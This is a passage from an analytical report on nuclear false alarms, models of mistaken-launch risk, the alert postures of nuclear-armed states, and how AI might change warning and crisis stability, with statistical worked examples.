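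The other two false alarms began inside NORAD's computers. On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test sent its data to the live warning displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, then that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, gives this account in his memoir, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Early press reports blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

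On June 3, 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles and then many more. SAC's crews ran to their bombers and started the engines, even though NORAD had told SAC that it saw no launches.

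Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts disagreed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. When NORAD reproduced the fault on June 6, SAC's crews started their engines again.

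The changes that followed dealt with both the errors and the reactions to them:

- NORAD built a separate site for testing software, as GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, explains. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but had not received the money.
- Its engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning, added checks for errors, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts.
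- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs also ordered commands not to raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is a far smaller step than launching a missile. But neither rules out that a Soviet commander could have seen bombers preparing for takeoff and feared an attack.

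AI with better pattern recognition could have identified the rocket body sooner or corrected the projected path of the training missile. It would not have kept test data out of the live system or repaired the faulty chip, although software that checked messages for plausibility might have caught the chip's random twos. New software can also introduce computer errors of its own. Analysts assessing whether AI is helping should therefore count sensor errors separately from computer errors.

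Marsh wrote that there had been no false alarms since 1980, but GAO reported in September 1985 that the false events had not stopped. Marsh probably counted only threat assessment conferences, whereas GAO included errors that officers had dealt with before that stage.

### A model of mistaken launch

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree should remove nearly all false alarms, as long as the sensors fail independently. Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year and estimated how often a second would begin within 27 minutes of the last, so that the two overlapped long enough to permit a launch. The chance is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so such an overlap would occur on average about once every 19,500 years.

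That figure is reliable only if the sensors' errors are independent. A single program that merges satellite and radar data could make both appear to show the same attack. If AI takes over the merging, agreement between the two sensors may be weaker evidence of an attack than it used to be.

Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model. It is a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. A mistaken launch requires a false alarm, officers who take it to the country's leaders, and leaders who decide to launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of alarms by the chances of the later steps, then adds up the results for calm periods and crises. It also includes nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this contributes little. To represent uncertainty, the model draws each input at random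 from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Values in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of a possible attack | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255 a year, equally likely | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year, with chances of 4/7 and 3/7 | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| US-Russian crises | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's estimates |
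| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to resolve an evaluation | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch after an attack conference in a calm period | 0 to 1, average 1/3 | One case, in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 1, average 1/2 | No cases |

In 1995, Russian warning systems misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile. Russia's leaders considered retaliating but did not.

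Crises matter so much in the model because they lower the standard of evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the other side's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so a warning from either satellites or radars is enough. The hundreds of minor evaluations then become dangerous if officers cannot resolve them in time.

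The model assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes, the share of evaluations still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 1 percent remain unresolved when there are 16 minutes to decide, and 75 percent when there is one minute. At the 1980 rate, a three-week crisis would include about nine evaluations in the United States alone.

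Averaged over the model's inputs, a crisis is under way for only about 14 hours a year, but crises account for roughly half of the average risk. In the main version of the model, the average chance of a mistaken launch is 0.02 a year and the median is 0.009. A second version, which assumes that leaders would never believe a warning in a calm period, gives an average of 0.01 and a median of 0.003, with a 90 percent range from 0.00001 to 0.05.

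The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch during a crisis. Nobody has data on it, so the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which strongly affects the result. Dividing the average risk in the second version by the average chance of a crisis, about 0.027, gives almost 0.4 expected mistaken launches per crisis. That seems too high, although a single crisis without a launch, the Cuban missile crisis, is not enough to disprove it. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

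Other assumptions are doubtful. The alarm rates come from seven years of American data, already thirty years old in 2013, and the model applies them to Russia as well. The exponential distribution may underestimate how often alarms take a long time to resolve. According to NORAD's talking paper, the conference of June 3, 1980, ended roughly half an hour after the first false display. With an average of 3.5 minutes, the distribution implies that only about one evaluation in 5,000 should last that long. But officers had stopped believing the warning much earlier, so it is unclear which moment should count as its resolution.

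Barrett and colleagues' model is also a poor guide to what would happen if AI reduced false alarms. Its estimated risk falls less than in proportion to the alarm rate, largely because of how they estimate the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to an attack conference. If none of n past conferences has done so, their method gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next one. With two conferences a year for 37 years, n is 74 and the yearly rate of attack conferences is 2/76, or about 0.026. With one a year, n is 37 and the rate is 1/39, also about 0.026. Halving the number of conferences hardly changes the result because a shorter record without escalation is weaker evidence that the next conference won't escalate. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance about the past, but it does not predict how fewer alarms would affect officers.

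### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose that alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. An analyst knows the old rate and wants to test whether it has doubled. She accepts a 5 percent chance of announcing an increase when there is none and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling.

Let b be the number of alarms expected at the old rate during the time she watches. The actual number will vary around b with a standard deviation of √b. If the rate has doubled, it will vary around 2b with a standard deviation of √(2b). Her threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above b to keep the error at 5 percent, and 0.84 standard deviations below 2b to detect 80 percent of doublings:

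b + 1.645√b = 2b − 0.84√(2b)

The solution is b ≈ 8. The normal approximation used here is slightly off for such small numbers, and exact Poisson probabilities give about nine. With nine alarms expected at the old rate, she should conclude that the rate has risen if she counts 15 or more. A count that high occurs about 4 percent of the time at the old rate and 79 percent of the time at twice the old rate.

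Detecting a halving takes about twice as long. With nine alarms expected, she would have to see three or fewer before she could rule out chance at the 5 percent level, and even a halved rate would produce so few only about a third of the time. She needs to wait until about 19 alarms would have been expected. Dividing by the yearly rate gives the waiting times:

| Event | Old rate | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a halving |
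|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarm | 1 a year | 9 years | 19 years |
| Minor alarm | 100 a year | About a month | A little over two months |
| Nuclear war | 1% chance a year | 900 years | 1,900 years |

Barrett and colleagues do a calculation like the one in the last row for their own model. No mistaken launch occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but at 95 percent confidence this rules out only a yearly chance above about 8 percent.

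A larger change would show sooner. Between 1977 and 1980 there were six threat assessment conferences, or 1.5 a year. At that rate, three years without any, as in 1981 to 1983, would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. So something probably did change, but not necessarily the quality of the warnings. Marsh notes that by 1985 NORAD would probably not hold a threat assessment conference if the radar site could not confirm a launch. The same false warning would then appear in the middle column of her table instead of the right-hand one.

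The one-month figure for minor alarms, which makes them look much more useful because they are so frequent, requires a known and steady baseline that the historical counts did not have. Those counts average about 143 a year. A Poisson process with that average would produce between 119 and 167 alarms in nearly every year, but only the 1980 count, 149, falls in that range. The variance of the seven counts is about 46 times their average, whereas in a Poisson process the two would be about equal.

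NORAD officers held 78 evaluations in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, so the rate nearly doubled without AI software. If NORAD had installed such software at the start of 1980, an analyst using 1979 as her baseline would have expected 39 evaluations by June 30. She would have found a statistically significant increase and wrongly blamed the software.

A crude correction for the extra variation is to multiply the number of expected alarms by 46, which turns one month into about four years. Even this is optimistic, because the correction assumes that good and bad years come at random, but the actual counts rose every year. Waiting longer would have let an analyst measure the trend more precisely without learning its cause. To find the cause, she would need to adjust for the number of missile tests, the sensors in use and the rules for calling a conference, or run the old and new software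 on the same data.

### Why fewer alarms can mean more risk

Suppose a warning system produces two serious false alarms a year, and leaders would believe one in 1,000 of them strongly enough to launch. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 2 × 0.001, or 0.002. New software then cuts false alarms to one a year, but leaders trust the new system more and would act on three in 1,000. The yearly risk is now 1 × 0.003, or 0.003, which is 50 percent higher than before despite the drop in false alarms.

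These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect officers to believe alarms more as alarms become rarer. Let a be the yearly rate of real attacks and f the yearly rate of false alarms. If the system detects every real attack, the chance that a given alarm is real is a/(a + f). When real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, this is close to a/f, so halving the false alarms doubles the chance that the next alarm is real, and a careful officer should take it more seriously. If the willingness to launch rose in the same proportion, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch would not change. Better software reduces that risk only if belief rises by a smaller factor than false alarms fall. In the example, belief tripled when the evidence justified only a doubling, which is the kind of overtrust that Horowitz expects in the early years of a technology.

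Whether people believe a warning also depends on circumstances outside the warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that officers doubted the 1979 warning from the start partly because tension between the superpowers was low. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained by then, so tension was only relatively low. People also differed in how much they believed the warning. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a very high probability that it was false, but Brzezinski, who knew of it only from telephone calls, was convinced that the United States had to hit back.

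Risk can change substantially while the number of false alarms stays the same. Barrett and colleagues modeled what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each could be confident that the other was doing so. In the model, officers had more time to resolve each false alarm, and the median risk fell from 0.009 to 0.003 a year, although the number of false alarms did not change. Similarly, SAC's new instructions in 1980 made bomber crews less likely to react to a false message from NORAD but did nothing to prevent such messages.

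Officers can also distrust warnings too much. Hart and Goldwater worried about the "air of confusion" on June 3 after officers had decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. A state that expects its officers to hesitate may doubt that it can launch in time, which gives it another reason to put forces on higher alert.

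### Data that would remove the ambiguity

A falling alarm count could mean that the software has become better at telling missiles from other things, or only that it now requires more evidence before reporting anything. The number of missed launches would help show which is true. Missile tests can provide some of this data, since other sources often reveal when a test took place. NORAD in Marsh's time processed a test like any other launch, even when intelligence had announced it. Suppose that alarms fall from 100 to 50 a year while the system observes 200 known launches each year. If it still misses two launches a year, the software has improved. If missed launches rise from two to twelve a year, the system has traded more missed launches for fewer false alarms. Tests usually involve only a few missiles, though, so they provide little evidence of how the software would handle a mass attack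 or an enemy trying to deceive it.

The time it takes to resolve an alarm may matter more than the number of alarms. In the formula Barrett and colleagues use, cutting the average time from 3.5 minutes to 2 minutes would reduce the share of evaluations that last more than ten minutes from 6 percent to 0.7 percent. A log should record when officers first doubted a warning, when they rejected it and when forces returned to normal, because these moments were far apart on June 3, 1980. It should list the longest cases as well as the average, because software that clears easy alarms in seconds but leaves officers baffled by the hard ones could improve the average and still make a mistaken launch more likely.

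Operator overrides, in which officers reject the software's judgment, would show whether people are still checking it. The number of overrides is ambiguous because it falls both when the software makes fewer mistakes and when officers stop looking for them. The share of mistakes that officers catch is more useful. If the software makes twelve errors in a year and officers catch ten, two get through, but if a better version makes four and officers catch only one, three get through. The log should also include overrides that turn out to be wrong, because dismissing a correct warning is also dangerous. Experiments with planted errors can't replace operational records, because only those records show how officers behave on an ordinary night shift.

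Each entry would also need to record the software version and the rules in force at the time. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically, so even alarms from the same day may not be comparable across command posts.

It would be good evidence that AI was making warning safer if serious alarms fell under unchanged rules, missed tests did not rise, the hardest cases were resolved faster, and officers still caught most errors. Fewer alarms combined with slower resolution or fewer caught errors would count against it. The records needed to check this might not exist, even in secret. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could tell senators only that such errors might happen two or three times a year.

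## Alert levels and launch postures

A false alarm is more dangerous if missiles can be launched within minutes than if crews must first fetch warheads from storage. Outside researchers publish yearly estimates of this readiness for all nine nuclear-armed states, so it is easier to follow than warning software or false alarms. But it is harder to interpret, because states change their readiness for many reasons and rarely explain them fully.

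A temporary alert is a rise in readiness during a crisis, exercise or false alarm, and may last minutes or weeks. A standing posture is how a state runs its nuclear forces in ordinary times. It covers whether warheads sit on missiles, whether war plans allow a launch before the attacker's missiles land, who may give the order, how many submarines are on patrol, and how often mobile launchers leave their garrisons.

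The United States ranks its readiness on the DEFCON scale, from 5 (peacetime) to 1 (maximum). Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3 in October 1973, when US leaders feared that the Soviet Union would intervene in the Arab-Israeli war. Confrontations between governments caused both alerts, but a false alarm can also raise readiness briefly. During one in November 1979, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

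Serious alerts are too rare for their number to show an effect of AI. If one occurred every twenty years, an analyst would need about 180 years to detect a doubling of that rate. The circumstances of a single alert could be more informative, especially if officers were known to have raised readiness because of a software warning.

### Where the nine states stand

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the fullest recent estimates, which are for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

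| State | Usable stockpile | Deployed | Share deployed | Standing posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 48% | Missiles on high alert |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 41% | Missiles on high alert |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 53% | One submarine always on patrol |
| France | 290 | 280 | 97% | Some missile warheads on high alert |
| China | 620 | 34 | 5% | Most warheads stored apart from launchers |
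| India | 190 | 12 | 6% | Most warheads stored; occasional armed patrols possible |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 0% | Warheads in storage |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 0% | Warheads in storage |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 0% | Warheads in storage; official ambiguity |

Not all deployed warheads are on alert. The American count of deployed warheads includes about 300 weapons kept at domestic bomber bases and 100 to 120 bombs in Europe, which crews would have to load onto aircraft. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of the 4,012 deployed warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

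The deployed total rose by about 100 warheads during 2025, but much of that increase may not reflect a change in posture. Russia accounts for 78 of the additional warheads, mainly because the researchers reassessed its deployments. India accounts for 12 and China for 10, and both estimates are very uncertain. The same two researchers also contribute to the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In that series, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put China's total at approximately 600 warheads in July, 20 fewer than the SIPRI figure for January. That difference is as large as China's estimated growth in all of 2025.

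Deploying more warheads does not always reduce stability. A submarine can retaliate only if it carries warheads, so armed patrols could make China and India more confident of their second-strike capability and less hurried in a crisis. But submarines that patrol close to another country's coast shorten that country's warning time. Plans to launch before incoming missiles hit are a clearer sign of danger than an increase in deployed warheads.

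### American and Russian launch options

The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and about 970 warheads on submarines. Its war plans include options to fire the silo missiles quickly when sensors indicate an attack. The Pentagon calls this launch under attack and reasons that a Russian surprise attack could otherwise destroy the missiles in the ground. President Obama pledged to take the missiles off high alert, but his administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy kept them on alert.

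The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in 2015 that submarines would deter Russia anyway. By its count, an attack that destroyed every silo would still have left about 1,050 of 1,500 missile warheads for retaliation. Officials also argued that taking missiles off alert was dangerous because both sides might race to put them back on in a crisis. The organization answered that a president could remove the quick-launch options from the war plans, so nobody would have a reason to re-alert.

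The objection is strong as long as submarines stay hidden, although a surprise attack could also destroy those in port. If AI made submarines at sea easier to find, the case for launching early would be stronger. An American policy review that gave this as its reason would be good evidence of AI's influence, but the Trump administration conducted no such review in 2025.

Russia also keeps missiles on high alert. Both governments have defended the practice for decades by pointing to multiple-warhead missiles, each of which could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. That argument predates modern AI and does not depend on it.

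### China's move toward launching on warning

For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack. The Pentagon's 2019 report on China's military described launch on warning as an aspiration in Chinese military writing. According to Kristensen and Korda, the Pentagon has assessed since 2022 that China is implementing an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles before incoming ones could destroy them.

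According to Defence24's article *Launch on warning*, David Logan and Phillip Saunders concluded in a 2025 study for a Pentagon agency that China had assembled everything a launch-on-warning strategy requires: sensors that can detect and track missiles, forces that can launch within minutes, and a command chain that can decide in time. The Pentagon's 2025 report describes Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large radars could then probably confirm the attack.

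If Chinese leaders waited for radar confirmation, the posture would be launch under attack rather than launch on warning in the strict sense. The Pentagon's description covers what the equipment can do and does not establish that the leaders would wait.

Several points remain in dispute:

- The Pentagon reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. No public evidence shows that they carry nuclear warheads, though some might during drills.
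- American officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. Outsiders cannot check this.
- China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would not use nuclear weapons first. A launch after a genuine warning could be consistent with that pledge, but a launch after a false alarm would break it.
- The Chinese embassy in Washington, responding to a draft of the Pentagon's 2025 report, maintained that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, according to Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, a Bosnian newspaper article.

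The warning network is also small. Estimates range from three to five satellites, and Defence24 reports that losing one could blind the whole system. Chinese analysts want more sensors, and until China has them, it has an obvious motive to use AI to get more out of its existing sensors. Fear of missing a stealthy attack would strengthen that motive, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this fear will drive wider and faster use of AI.

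### What observers can and cannot see

Commercial satellite images show large outdoor objects well. Kristensen and Korda used them to find that Russia had dispersed many of its strategic bombers to three other air bases during 2025. The images don't show why, but Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers that year, so protection from drones is a more likely reason than fear of an AI-assisted nuclear strike.

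Satellite images are much worse at showing warheads. They show new roads, fences, air defenses and a rail transfer site at a depot in Belarus that may hold Russian nuclear weapons, but by January 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence of warheads in the country. It is similarly hard to tell from an image whether a closed silo contains a warhead. Each image also captures a single moment, so a mobile launcher could leave its garrison and return between two satellite passes.

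Patrol counts are also easy to misread. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, but its patrols have reportedly lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days recently. If each submarine leaves as the previous one returns, 65-day patrols require about 5.6 departures a year, and 175-day patrols require about 2.1. An observer who counted departures would see a fall of more than 60 percent, although a submarine was at sea every day in both periods. Maintenance delays explain much of the change. Long patrols may affect safety because they strain crews, but they are not evidence about AI.

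Exercises show what forces prepare to do. *Russian military practices raising nuclear-capable units to highest combat readiness* (Teslova, May 2026) reported a Russian drill with more than 64,000 people. Missile units practiced collecting warheads for Iskander missiles, fitting them and moving covertly to launch positions. Russia's top general told President Putin that units had received nuclear munitions, but Russian exercises typically use dummy warheads, according to Japan Today's *Russia flexes nuclear muscles as tensions rise with NATO*. Someone watching a truck leave a depot could not tell whether it carried nuclear or dummy warheads.

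An exercise can also resemble a real alert. US Strategic Command announced its annual exercise on the day it began in October 2026, according to Defence24's *Global Thunder 27* (2026). US European Command later said the exercise was not a response to any country or event. Amateur observers tracked B-52 bombers flying from North Dakota into Canada, but flight-tracking data could not show what weapons the bombers carried or whether every flight was part of the exercise, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*.

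Published doctrine is easy to obtain but open to interpretation. Russia's latest, from November 2024, appears to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Putin called their use an exceptional measure of last resort. Six months later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that the same doctrine permits a preventive nuclear strike if the state's existence is in danger or Russia suffers unacceptable damage, according to *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Medvedev may have been describing real plans or trying to frighten Russia's opponents.

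None of these methods reveals advance authority to launch, since a government can grant it in a secret order without moving any weapons. Outsiders are also losing official data. Britain stopped publishing its numbers of deployed warheads and missiles in 2021, and official figures on American and Russian deployments ended with the New START treaty in February 2026.

### What better tracking would change

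Changes in posture are an indirect test of the disputed claim that AI will help states find and attack submarines and mobile launchers. A government that believed its hidden forces were becoming easier to find would have strong reasons to operate them differently, even if it never explained why.

If AI can track submarines and mobile missiles, the states that depend most on hiding them will probably react first. British and Chinese submarines reach the open ocean through known narrow waters, where an opponent could place sensors in advance. If Britain lost confidence in its submarines, it might change their routes, put more of them to sea or build another kind of nuclear force. China might keep its submarines in defended waters near home. States with mobile missiles might disperse them in peacetime, move them more often, fit their warheads in advance or build decoys. They might also plan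 to launch earlier.

If the skeptics are right, these changes should appear only where there is another good reason for them. A government that shared Horowitz's doubts about tracking would see little reason to give up a posture that depends on hiding. But a lack of reaction is only moderate evidence that tracking does not work, because a government may not know about an opponent's progress or may respond in ways nobody can see.

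Britain plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs so that it can join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which allies' planes would deliver American bombs. Because the purchase would end Britain's sole reliance on submarines, an analyst applying such a test could easily mistake it for a hedge against submarine tracking. But the aircraft would not give Britain an independent replacement for its submarines, since the bombs would be American.

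### Second-strike confidence and dangerous uses of AI

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. Posture data could help test this. A government that believes it can retaliate has little to gain from a system that is faster but less reliable. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. He thinks American confidence may be one reason senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI in core parts of the nuclear system.

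A fair test would define "dangerous" in advance. The definition could reasonably cover letting software launch weapons or transfer launch authority, removing the officers who check warnings, and putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. It would exclude software that schedules repairs. Researchers would also have to rank each state's confidence without looking at its use of AI. Otherwise they might treat a risky AI project as proof of low confidence, and the prediction would always appear correct.

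The prediction would gain support if vulnerable states adopted these uses first, and more if a state lost interest in them as its forces became harder to destroy. It would lose support if a state with secure submarines removed people from missile warning, or if vulnerable states had the technology for many years and chose not to use it. The absence of such a system would not be evidence either way if the state could not build one.

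Nine states are too few for a strong statistical test. Suppose researchers classify four as having low confidence, and four states eventually adopt dangerous uses. There are 126 ways to choose four states from nine, so the chance that the adopters would be exactly those four by luck is 1/126, or 0.8 percent. If only three of the four matched, the result could easily be luck. There are 20 ways to choose three low-confidence states and one other, so the chance of at least three matches is 21/126, or about 17 percent. These figures also assume that states choose independently, but governments copy and react to one another.

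Horowitz expects autocratic leaders to be more willing to take risks with AI because they distrust their soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and a launch. Evidence from North Korea would fit either this explanation or one based on a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. India and China would be more useful cases, because India is a democracy whose missile submarines are still few and new, while China is an autocracy whose forces are becoming harder to destroy. If China remained cautious while India took risks, confidence would look like the better explanation.

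Russia is the only supporting case so far, and it is weaker than it looks. Horowitz cites Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, but he already knew of that interest when he made the prediction. Russia also has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so it is not obvious that it doubts its ability to retaliate. Horowitz argues that Russia feels inferior to the United States in conventional forces and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but the prediction is harder to refute if it covers states that feel weak in conventional forces as well as states that doubt their ability to retaliate.

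Horowitz's argument may also be incomplete for China. China's warning network should make its leaders more confident that they can retaliate, and therefore less tempted to take risks with AI. But a plan to launch within minutes gives commanders a new reason to want faster software. If AI took over more of China's warning work as its forces grew more secure, that would indicate that time pressure from its launch plans mattered more than its leaders' confidence that they could retaliate.

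### Perimeter and Poseidon

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, the system checked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. A modern version could use AI to judge whether an attack had taken place.

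Such a system could make its owner more patient, because leaders who believe that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The danger is that the system might mistakenly detect a nuclear strike and lose contact with leaders at the same time. In a conventional war, a cyberattack or an attack on communications could cut off contact without any nuclear strike, so the contact check might fail just when false detections were most likely. An opponent would worry about this risk and could not inspect the system to assess it.

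If Perimeter reassured Moscow, Moscow should have relaxed its launch posture somewhat. Russia still keeps missiles on high alert, so any reassurance was not enough to end that practice. Perimeter might still have made Soviet or Russian leaders more willing to wait in a particular crisis, but posture data would not show this.

Horowitz notes disagreement over whether Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo, exists and how close it is to deployment. Russia claimed to have tested it in October 2025. The next month, Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon. The submarine may enter service in late 2026. In theory, a Poseidon could wait near an enemy coast for years, with nobody on board to notice a mistake. Russia might value a weapon that could survive a first strike and that missile defenses could not stop. The United States would have to consider an attack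 that its missile-warning satellites would not detect.

How Russia operates Poseidon is therefore a better indicator than whether it owns one. Keeping the torpedoes on a crewed submarine, under orders like those for other missile submarines, would add a means of retaliation while leaving people in control. Leaving armed torpedoes unattended near foreign coasts would be much more dangerous. Satellites could photograph the submarine *Khabarovsk* in port but probably not a torpedo on the seabed. The submarine took a decade to build, so Russia's decision to build it cannot have been a response to today's language models.

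### Separating AI from other causes

Several developments besides AI give states reasons to change their postures. Each threatens some forces more than others, which helps to tell these developments apart. The patterns in this table are reasoned expectations that no study has yet tested.

| Development | What it threatens most | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided tracking | Submarines and mobile launchers | More movement, decoys, new patrol areas |
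| Growth in an opponent's accurate warheads | Missiles in silos | Earlier launch, more weapons at sea |
| Missile defense | Warheads in flight | More warheads, unusual weapons such as Poseidon |
| Hypersonic and other fast missiles | Leaders and command posts | Faster decisions, advance launch authority |
| Worse relations | Everything | Higher readiness across all forces |

Kristensen and Korda attribute nuclear modernization to aging weapons, the desire for new capabilities, media hype and corporate lobbying, the lack of arms control, and, perhaps most important, the wish to keep a secure second strike as opponents improve. Their explanation does not mention AI, though AI could be one of those improvements. Other causes have clearer support. For example, Russia and China said in May 2026 that President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defense threatened strategic stability.

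China's buildup also has a political explanation. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size and shape of the country's force have depended on whom its leaders see as their main adversary. By this account, China designed its force with the Soviet Union in mind and is now adapting it to the United States. AI could still be a factor, since American surveillance may be one of Chinese leaders' worries. But the timing suggests that AI was not the original cause, because China has been building its large warning radars since 2009, well before modern AI was a prominent concern in nuclear strategy.

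Su and colleagues warn that AI could add to the pressure, and that a state afraid of falling behind might diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning or launch under attack. This is reasonable, but China's posture does not confirm it, because the older explanations predict much the same thing.

A state's stated reason for changing its posture would help show whether AI was the cause, particularly if it appeared in an internal document or in testimony that the speaker did not want publicized. Public complaints about an opponent's AI are weaker evidence, because they can justify a buildup that the government wanted anyway. Timing would help if the state changed its posture soon after learning of a particular tracking system and had not already planned to. The most useful evidence would be a change limited to hidden forces, because silos stay in the same place and AI that finds moving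 targets adds little to the danger they face.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that fear of AI tracking is driving a state's posture. She then sees its mobile launchers disperse, which she thinks has a 60 percent chance of happening if that fear is the cause and a 40 percent chance otherwise. This multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises her estimate to only about 27 percent. Suppose instead that the launchers disperse while silos and bombers stay as they were, a pattern with a 30 percent chance if that fear is the cause and a 5 percent chance otherwise. This multiplies the original odds by six and raises her estimate to 60 percent. The second pattern is stronger evidence because other causes would seldom produce it.

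### How soon a change would show

Large temporary alerts usually become visible within hours or days. The DEFCON 3 alert of 1973 was in the news the next day. Strategic Command announced its 2026 exercise on the first day, and Russia's defense ministry described its May exercise while it was under way. Governments chose to publicize these cases or could not hide them. A covert dispersal might take longer to detect, and a quiet order to a submarine might never become public. Even quick detection is of limited use, because the dangerous period has already begun by the time observers notice a real alert.

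Changes in standing posture take years to appear. The Pentagon's reports described a Chinese aspiration in 2019 and its implementation in 2022, though Defence24 places the change four years after the first report. That interval includes both the time China took to build the system and the time American analysts took to recognize it. Publication adds further delay. The Pentagon's report of December 23, 2025, covers events only through the start of that year, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

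Two to five years is a reasonable estimate of the reaction time for a shift in launch doctrine that involves new silos, radars or submarines. Construction sometimes gives an earlier clue, as China's radars did. A change that consists only of new orders or new software leaves nothing to photograph, and outsiders might learn of it only from a leak, a defector or a crisis.

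## Use of hotlines and other crisis communication

A government that sees an opponent's forces go on alert can ask why, and a quick, believable answer may prevent a dangerous misreading. AI could make communication harder by producing convincing fake messages, or by causing incidents that nobody ordered or can immediately explain. It could also help, for example by speeding up translation.

### The main channels

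The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Stanley Center (2020), they did so because officials worried more about accidents, misperception and miscommunication than about deliberate nuclear war, which seemed too devastating to be likely.

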